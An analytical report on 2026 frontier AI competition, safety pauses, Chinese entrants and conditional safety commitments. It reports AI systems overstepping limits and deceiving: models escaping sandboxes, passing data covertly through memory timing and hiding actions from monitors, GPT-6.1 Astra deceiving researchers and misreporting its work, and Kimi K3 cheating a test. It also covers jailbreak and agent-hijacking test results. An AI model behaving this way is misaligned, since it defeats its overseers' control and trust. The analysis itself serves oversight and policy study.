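On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It then instructed teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes one experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

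OpenAI's pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October without a live internet connection, and the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI made this public in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

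METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two nonprofits that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

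While training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times, which also attributed the decision to safety standards. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

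This decision is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses are, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product. OpenAI was also competing for the lead at the time, as Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and called it the new leading model in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). However, customers would have quickly noticed that the business assistant opened applications without permission and misreported its work, which would have made it hard to sell. Commercial caution and safety therefore both favored the decision.

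### What the pauses cost

The table shows the main decisions at the two companies from August to November 2026.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Says Astra may be Critical and pauses some work with it | |
| 14 August | | Says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week training pause | |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run | |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical | Releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
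| 3 September | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 22 September | | Releases Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | Resumes training offline | |
| 9 November | | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |

A company can keep selling finished models while it pauses training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week of 21 September, during its second pause. Customers saw little slowdown until the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

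The August pause didn't keep OpenAI from the capability lead, which it took shortly afterwards. It is harder to say who led in the autumn, because each company could point to a measure on which it was ahead. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reported that its model was 5.5 points ahead at about 5 per cent of the cost.

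Even if Anthropic was ahead by November, the pauses probably weren't long enough to explain its lead. They lasted 25 days in total, and in that time the frontier usually advances about one point on Epoch AI's index, well inside the margin of error. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the frontier usually advances less than two points in that time. The largest training run was on hold for longer than two weeks, though, and the effects of that delay may appear only in later models.

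There is no sign that OpenAI's revenue fell either. The only late September figure, from unnamed sources, was far higher than the one from mid-August. The financial effects appeared instead in the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had moved the sale to the following year and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale, and its *Announcements* page dates the start of its presentations to investors to 10 November, the day after it released Fable 5.2.

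OpenAI's next release came a week later, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. It cut Astra's price by 20 per cent, to $8 per million units of input text and $40 per million units of output. This matched the prices of Anthropic's new models, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, although Inc. Russia described it as undercutting Anthropic.

By December, OpenAI was again training and releasing frontier models, with internet access still cut off during training. Both GPT-6.2 models had the Critical rating for cybersecurity. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for its ability to help improve AI, the capability that most worries many supporters of pacing. Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and neither company had fully returned to its spring practices.

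### Was it rank or incidents?

The episodes before 2026 give some support to the claim that developers cut safety work when they lose the lead. Google's faster reviews after ChatGPT's release fit the claim best. The timing of o3's short tests also fits, but the shortening probably began earlier. OpenAI declared its code red in response to losing rank, but there is no documented cut in safety work. GPT-4o is evidence against the claim, because OpenAI was ahead when it rushed the model's tests. In all of these cases, a rival was close enough to threaten the company's next launch, whether or not the company was ahead.

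The 2026 pauses contradict the claim more directly. In August, OpenAI was behind Anthropic on the public index and, by the available figures, in revenue, but it still stopped some of its training. Stopping may have been easier because OpenAI had Astra in reserve and could expect to retake the lead. It stopped again in September while it was ahead, which makes the two pauses hard to explain by rank alone.

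Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's restrictions and pauses better than changes of leader do. Its first restrictions came immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face, and its second pause followed another escape. Epoch AI's index recorded changes of leader on 9 June and 3 September, and no known pause followed either. OpenAI cited the July attack, Astra's cyber capability and rapid progress in its research, and didn't mention its rank. But according to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards.

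Part of OpenAI's response followed from an existing rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. Once Astra's test results came in, OpenAI had to either act or break a published promise while journalists were already asking about the attack. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so it had more freedom to continue.

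The risk of losing staff may also have contributed to the pause. Axios reports that OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems, among others. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Competition for talent can sometimes encourage restraint, because a company that appears reckless can fall behind by losing researchers.

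The more cynical explanations are hard to rule out. OpenAI chose which work to stop based on whether a model could run code or reach the internet. That makes sense as a security measure, and OpenAI would have had little reason to choose that way if it had wanted only to save money or computing power. However, it kept the largest training run on hold longest, and that run was presumably also among the most expensive.

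Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. OpenAI twice slowed down without such an assurance, but its pauses lasted days or weeks and set it back little compared with the longer delays that supporters of pacing want. The pauses show that a company will accept a short delay after a frightening event, but not that it would accept losing its position.

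Rank and incidents may not be separate causes. Before July, OpenAI hadn't monitored all the training and testing in which its models used tools, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do was "101 of agent monitoring". If OpenAI put off that work to keep up with Anthropic and Google, competition helped cause the accident that later slowed it down. No published document says that OpenAI did so. To find out, an investigator would need OpenAI's internal discussions of monitoring from before the attack, including what staff had asked for and why managers had refused or delayed it.

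## How have new entrants, from China and elsewhere, treated safety?

By the middle of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a safety framework, so outsiders could compare the companies' conduct with their promises. The developers that have since approached the frontier differ much more from one another in what they test, what they publish and whether they release their models' weights. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, attracted the most attention when it arrived.

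### DeepSeek-R1 and the reaction to it

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By the company's own figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, against 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so other developers could copy the method. R1 was weaker than o1 over a wider range of tests, on which Epoch AI gave it 139.3 points, and OpenAI kept the capability lead.

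A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion, or 17 per cent of its value, in a day. Many investors had read that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and left out earlier research and the purchase of chips. Nvidia's shares had passed their old price by the summer.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already promised it for about then. He also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August 2025 the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. No published document links a particular shortened safety test to R1. When the Financial Times reported 11 weeks later that OpenAI had hurried its tests, the newspaper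 blamed competition in general.

Most governments that acted quickly were worried about data. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app within ten days, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. Neither measure concerned catastrophic risk. Researchers at Cisco tested R1's safeguards that January, and the model refused none of their 50 harmful requests.

The clearest effect on safety policy came in July 2025, when the US government used its AI Action Plan to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI started with DeepSeek's models and reported that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In its tests, an updated version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards,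 compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the Chinese government gave AI a larger part in its plans for economic growth after R1 and began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It represents China abroad and advises the government, but when the paper was written, it didn't appear to be set up to test models. Its founders had probably begun planning it before R1 appeared, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was a response to R1.

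The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into spending more on science. The comparison is loose, because Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead, whereas an American company still led after R1's release. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on 20 January, the same day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the markets reacted, so the US government's turn against AI regulation did not begin with R1.

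### How close the Chinese developers came

By late 2026 several Chinese developers were competing with one another near the frontier, including Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a well-known leaderboard for web design code within a day of its July release, the first Chinese model to do so. On Epoch AI's broader index, Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind.

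Other developers were further behind. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9. The Alibaba and Z.ai models were level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

A developer's own figures can make the gap look much smaller than independent tests do. DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro in April 2026 suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI put it at about eight, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Independent tests are therefore a better guide to when a dangerous capability will spread.

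### What government testers found

The most detailed public examination of a Chinese model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). But it refused none of the ten practical tasks that required it to build an attack on real software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

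CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks worked. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed for the test, although American closed models did better. Z.ai had published no results on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards, so it had evidently done more safety work than its publications showed.

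Moonshot's safeguards were weaker. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting attacks. The table combines the published scores with the fuller figures in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The network test is the 32-step simulation that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

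| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, which customers can't do. The table therefore compares the models' abilities without accounting for requests those safeguards would block. A criminal might find a weaker model that never refuses more useful than a stronger one that blocks the request.

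CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that the centre had lost two leaders since April and had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship. His letter is partisan, but he is right that a testing body without stable leadership is easier to pressure. The British institute's separate tests are a useful check on CAISI's results. On the institute's narrow cyber tasks, as in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

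According to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an American start-up called Frontier Security misconfigured a test environment, which left Kimi K3 able to reach certain websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub. The model went to GitHub to look for answers. The widely repeated story that it escaped the environment and reached the open internet, as Khanna wrote, therefore needs correcting. Cheating on a test is a bad sign, but it is much less alarming than breaking out of a secure system.

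### What the Chinese developers disclose

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary AI safety commitments that an industry alliance had drafted. They promised to be more open about their models and to test them for dangers, but there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a later count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

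These numbers make the Chinese companies look bad, but perhaps not as bad as the headline does. Many of the 857 models must be small or minor versions, and an American developer might not publish separate reports for those either. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American count. The period also begins more than three years before the commitments, so the totals can't show whether signing made any difference. The finding about frontier models is stronger evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish dangerous-capability tests for their main releases.

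Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 for signs of agents misbehaving in training. DeepSeek was the most open, and MiniMax disclosed the least. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, but did not mention that the model had left its test environment to look for answers.

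None of the papers describes anything like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but this is weak evidence that nothing similar has happened, because China's rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but it took the list down and now says future findings will go through state databases. Colville argues that even a Chinese company that wants to disclose more needs the government's permission. American law doesn't guarantee disclosure either, and the public first heard of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself.

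### xAI, Meta and Mistral

Comparing Chinese entrants with those from other countries can help test whether nationality explains careless safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for limits on AI development, grades the main developers twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

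The next table covers the other six. Its scores come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and its record of who answered the institute's questions comes from NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

| Company | Country | Founded | Weights of its main models in mid-2026 | Place | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | 2004 (AI laboratory rebuilt in 2025) | Withheld for the newest model | 4th | Yes |
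| Z.ai | China | 2019 | Published | 5th | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 2009 | Some published | 6th | No |
| xAI | United States | 2023 | Mostly withheld | 7th (F, 0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | Published | 8th (F, 0.47) | No |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | Mostly published | 9th (F, 0.33) | No |

Nationality explains little of the ranking. The three failing companies come from three continents, and Z.ai finished above xAI. Open release doesn't explain it much better, since Z.ai publishes its weights and xAI mostly doesn't. Age fits more closely, because the three failing companies were all founded in 2023. A young company has fewer staff for safety reports and less practice writing them. But Anthropic was only two years older and ranked first, so age can't be the whole explanation.

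The last column matches the ranking most closely, since the four companies that didn't answer the survey are the bottom four. A company that neglects safety may have little to report, but the reviewers also had less information about the companies that didn't respond, which may have lowered some of their grades. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. The objection is partly fair, because a company that publishes its weights can't promise to monitor every user, but Mistral could still have answered questions about its tests and management.

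The ranking also changes quickly. In the previous edition, seven months earlier, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only the following month. Meta rose to fourth after it rebuilt its laboratory and replaced its open Llama models with Muse Spark, which it offered only as a service. Because Meta is only one company and made several changes at once, it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

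The established companies have not set an especially high standard either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Entrants that copied the leaders in 2026 would have adopted looser promises than the leaders had in 2024.

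### Open weights and the four-to-seven-month window

Open release matters a great deal to coordination, though it may explain little about a company's grades. A company that publishes its model's weights can't recall the model, and it can't watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard on copies that others run. Users can also train away the model's refusals. Restraint becomes harder to negotiate too, because other companies build on the published model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. A promise by DeepSeek wouldn't bind Rakuten or anyone else who had downloaded the model.

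In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated network attacks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

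Suppose that a leading developer finds at month 0 that its model can break into company networks, and gives access only to organisations that will use it to repair software. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the model can find 10,000 serious flaws and that defenders repair 15 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model matches the capability at month 4, attackers will find about 5,200 flaws still open, compared with about 3,200 if it does so at month 7.

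In this example, about 2,000 repairs therefore depend on the entrant. It could give defenders the three extra months by withholding its weights, even while selling the model as a monitored service. Two leading companies that agreed to restrict the capability could not gain those months without the entrant's help.

The British estimate, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, implied that an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. Kimi K3 came earlier, on 16 July, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Whether it matched Mythos Preview depends on the standard. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview in April. If one in ten is its true rate, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, though on a real network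 the failed attempts might set off alarms. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control and was far behind the best closed models.

UK AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and had cautioned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Even a single model's lag can vary by capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber capability and six months behind overall. The interval before an open model can help someone make a biological weapon could be longer than four to seven months or much shorter, so that range is not a sound basis for planning.

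An entrant that publishes its weights can still take some precautions first. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the model in August, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. By November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were releasing models that were less able to carry out cyberattacks and better able to defend against them. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. It had switched from closed to open release only in July, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, so its policy could easily change again.

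The timing suggests Beijing was the main cause. In October the Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and possibly restricting "world-leading" language models too. Misuse had also become harder to ignore. Ding and Anderson report that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. No published test yet shows how much of their ability to carry out attacks the new models have lost. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from the training data was cost-effective but couldn't eliminate the risk.

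### Distillation, and rivals who cooperated

The American companies have cooperated most strongly against an entrant over the copying of their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In *Nature* that September, DeepSeek replied that its R1 model hadn't learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but accepted that its base model, which was trained on web pages, would have taken in text written by other AI models.

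The accusations grew in 2026. In February Anthropic reported about 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In September the figure for Alibaba alone was 151 million, mostly involving software engineering and other long tasks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for part of that time, so any copying could have affected only the last stages of training. Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the evidence is in the logs of companies that compete with the accused.

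The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 does so well on general tests and so poorly on cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone training on Claude's answers would collect few examples of them. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on cyber training.

How much copying helps followers is also uncertain. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets followers recover about half of that. If so, a leader that restricts its best model keeps followers from learning from it as well as preventing public misuse. The estimate relies on only a few experiments, though, and followers can also save time by reading published research or buying older training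 data cheaply.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic also began hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who tried to extract it. Anthropic said early signs suggested this had reduced attackers' useful data by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expected them to find workarounds. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that the American government threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing vowed to retaliate.

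So an entrant can bring rivals together within months, but this was an unusually easy case. A company that warns its rivals about a suspicious account loses nothing if they don't do the same, whereas one that slows down alone may fall behind. The American companies were also protecting a shared lead. Their cooperation shows that they have a working channel and can use it quickly, which would help with warnings about dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker evidence that they would use the channel to limit themselves. The companies they have been guarding against also have little reason to join it.

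## Do safety commitments and laws still apply when the leader changes?

Safety commitments and laws can lose their effect when the market leader changes. A company may have written its commitment to weaken if a rival catches up or behaves carelessly. A pledge or law may also not cover the new leader, because that company never signed the pledge or falls below the thresholds for computing power or revenue.

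### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its April 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

The Charter promise is unusual because OpenAI's obligations under it increase when OpenAI falls behind. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. When Anthropic took the capability lead in June 2026, it also had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and OpenAI responded by releasing a stronger model. That doesn't necessarily break the promise, since a company can lead on capability tests without being close to AGI. The promise also doesn't apply if the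 leader is careless.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause for careless rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards that it requires in that area of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and it sets itself three further conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
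- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. The old version of its policy set capability levels and matched each one with safety and security measures, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't meet them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix then describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay development and deployment:

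- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary to do so. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- *Its competitors are careful.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

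The threshold for "highly capable" is far above having the best model. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI's contribution to research must plausibly have doubled the rate of progress. An ordinary change of leader, like those in Epoch AI's table, therefore wouldn't activate either commitment.

The appendix doesn't define how many months make a lead significant. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, it was 4.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. If Claude Fable 5 had been ahead by that much, Anthropic could have argued either that it had to wait or that it didn't.

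Google DeepMind's condition is less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google said that whether it adopted the document's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month depends on rivals less obviously. Meta rated a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model wouldn't meet that definition if a rival's published model already made the scenario possible. xAI's framework of August 2025 includes fixed limits, such as one answer for every 20 restricted questions on dangerous subjects. These limits don't change when a rival releases a model, although xAI can revise them.

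### An entrant releases a dangerous model

Suppose a new company publishes the weights of a model that has no working safeguards and gives novices real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI already sells a model with the same capability, which it rates High and protects accordingly.

OpenAI would first have to confirm that the entrant's model is as dangerous as it seems, which is fairly easy when anyone can download the weights. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, would review the evidence and recommend a response. The chief executive or a designee would make the decision, and could do so without the group. A board committee could review the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI doesn't require an outside body to agree at any stage.

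If OpenAI went ahead, it would have to announce the change, but the clause sets no deadline. The requirement to stay more protective than the entrant would barely constrain OpenAI. If its safeguards blocked 99 per cent of harmful requests and the entrant's blocked none, OpenAI could reduce its rate to 50 per cent and still be far more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would limit such a reduction, and OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

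A series of such decisions could add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the entrant's model gives an attacker a 10 per cent chance of success. A second company releases a slightly better model with reduced safeguards, which raises the chance to 12 per cent. It judges the difference too small to matter. If four more companies each add two points and compare their model only with the previous one, the chance reaches 20 per cent, though no company approved an increase of more than two points. OpenAI could avoid this by measuring the total increase in risk since a fixed date, but the clause doesn't specify one.

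The clause does not require OpenAI to restore its old standard afterwards. If the entrant improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own stronger, so its requirements might rise again. If the entrant went bankrupt, or defenders found a way to make the capability harmless, OpenAI could keep the lower standard until it chose to change it. If the model's weights were open, there may never be an obvious time to go back, because the dangerous copies would remain in circulation.

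A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions, including the public announcement, apply only when OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its standard or interpreted the existing one generously.

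OpenAI's definitions of danger are harder to weaken than its safeguards. To judge whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The entrant's release doesn't change that baseline, so OpenAI would still have to rate its own model High. Under Meta's wording, the same release could lower a model's rating.

The entrant would affect Anthropic differently. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against this kind of biological misuse whatever other companies do, so those should remain. But if the entrant were careless and also close to building a "highly capable" model, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, because one requires Anthropic to have a significant lead and the other requires all its competitors to be careful.

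Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match any better safety measure that a competitor had adopted at similar cost would still apply, but it doesn't require a delay. Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The board must approve any change to the text after consulting the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission, and Anthropic must publish the change by the day it takes effect. But Anthropic can decide that a lead has ended without changing the text, and the appendix doesn't require it to announce that decision.

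Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's commitments resume without a policy amendment. If the careless entrant dropped out of contention and Anthropic regained a significant lead, Anthropic would again have to contain the risk.

Moonshot came close to providing a real case in July 2026 with Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It is debatable whether the model met OpenAI's High standard, because part of that standard concerns attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and the simulated network the model broke into had no defenders. There is no public sign that OpenAI used the clause. It tightened its safeguards in the following months, though mainly because of what its own models had done. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was under little pressure to use the clause, since Moonshot wasn't ahead of it or taking much of its business.

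### The case for these clauses, and against

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that one developer's restraint achieves less when others ignore the danger. OpenAI points out that when a rival releases a model without safeguards, the risk to everyone rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less. Anthropic describes a collective action problem: if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

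OpenAI's argument is strongest for a capability that has already spread. Once a free model will help anyone with a task, refusing to help with it mostly inconveniences honest users. But the argument doesn't apply to capabilities the entrant lacks, so OpenAI's clause, which covers only the affected area, is better than Google's broad condition. Even within one area, a stronger model may help an attacker who failed with the free one.

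Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company announced it. The promise weakens when competition makes a company most want to be free of it. The clause is also a poor deterrent, because an entrant that already ignores safety has little to fear from a rival that lowers its own standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance required of safeguards.

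Critics objected to how Anthropic had presented its old promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who took significant responsibility for the policy's rewrite replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Critics answered that if Anthropic had meant the promise to be conditional, it could have said so in the promise.

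Openly conditional promises have some advantages. A company that promises to pause whatever happens, then rewrites the promise as the time to pause approaches, has misled anyone who relied on it. A condition that rivals can read in advance can also encourage them to be careful, as in the models where restraint lasts because each side copies the other. Anthropic's second commitment works this way, since it requires Anthropic to become more careful if its competitors do. OpenAI's clause only allows OpenAI to reduce its precautions, so OpenAI can use it to respond to rivals' carelessness but not to their caution.

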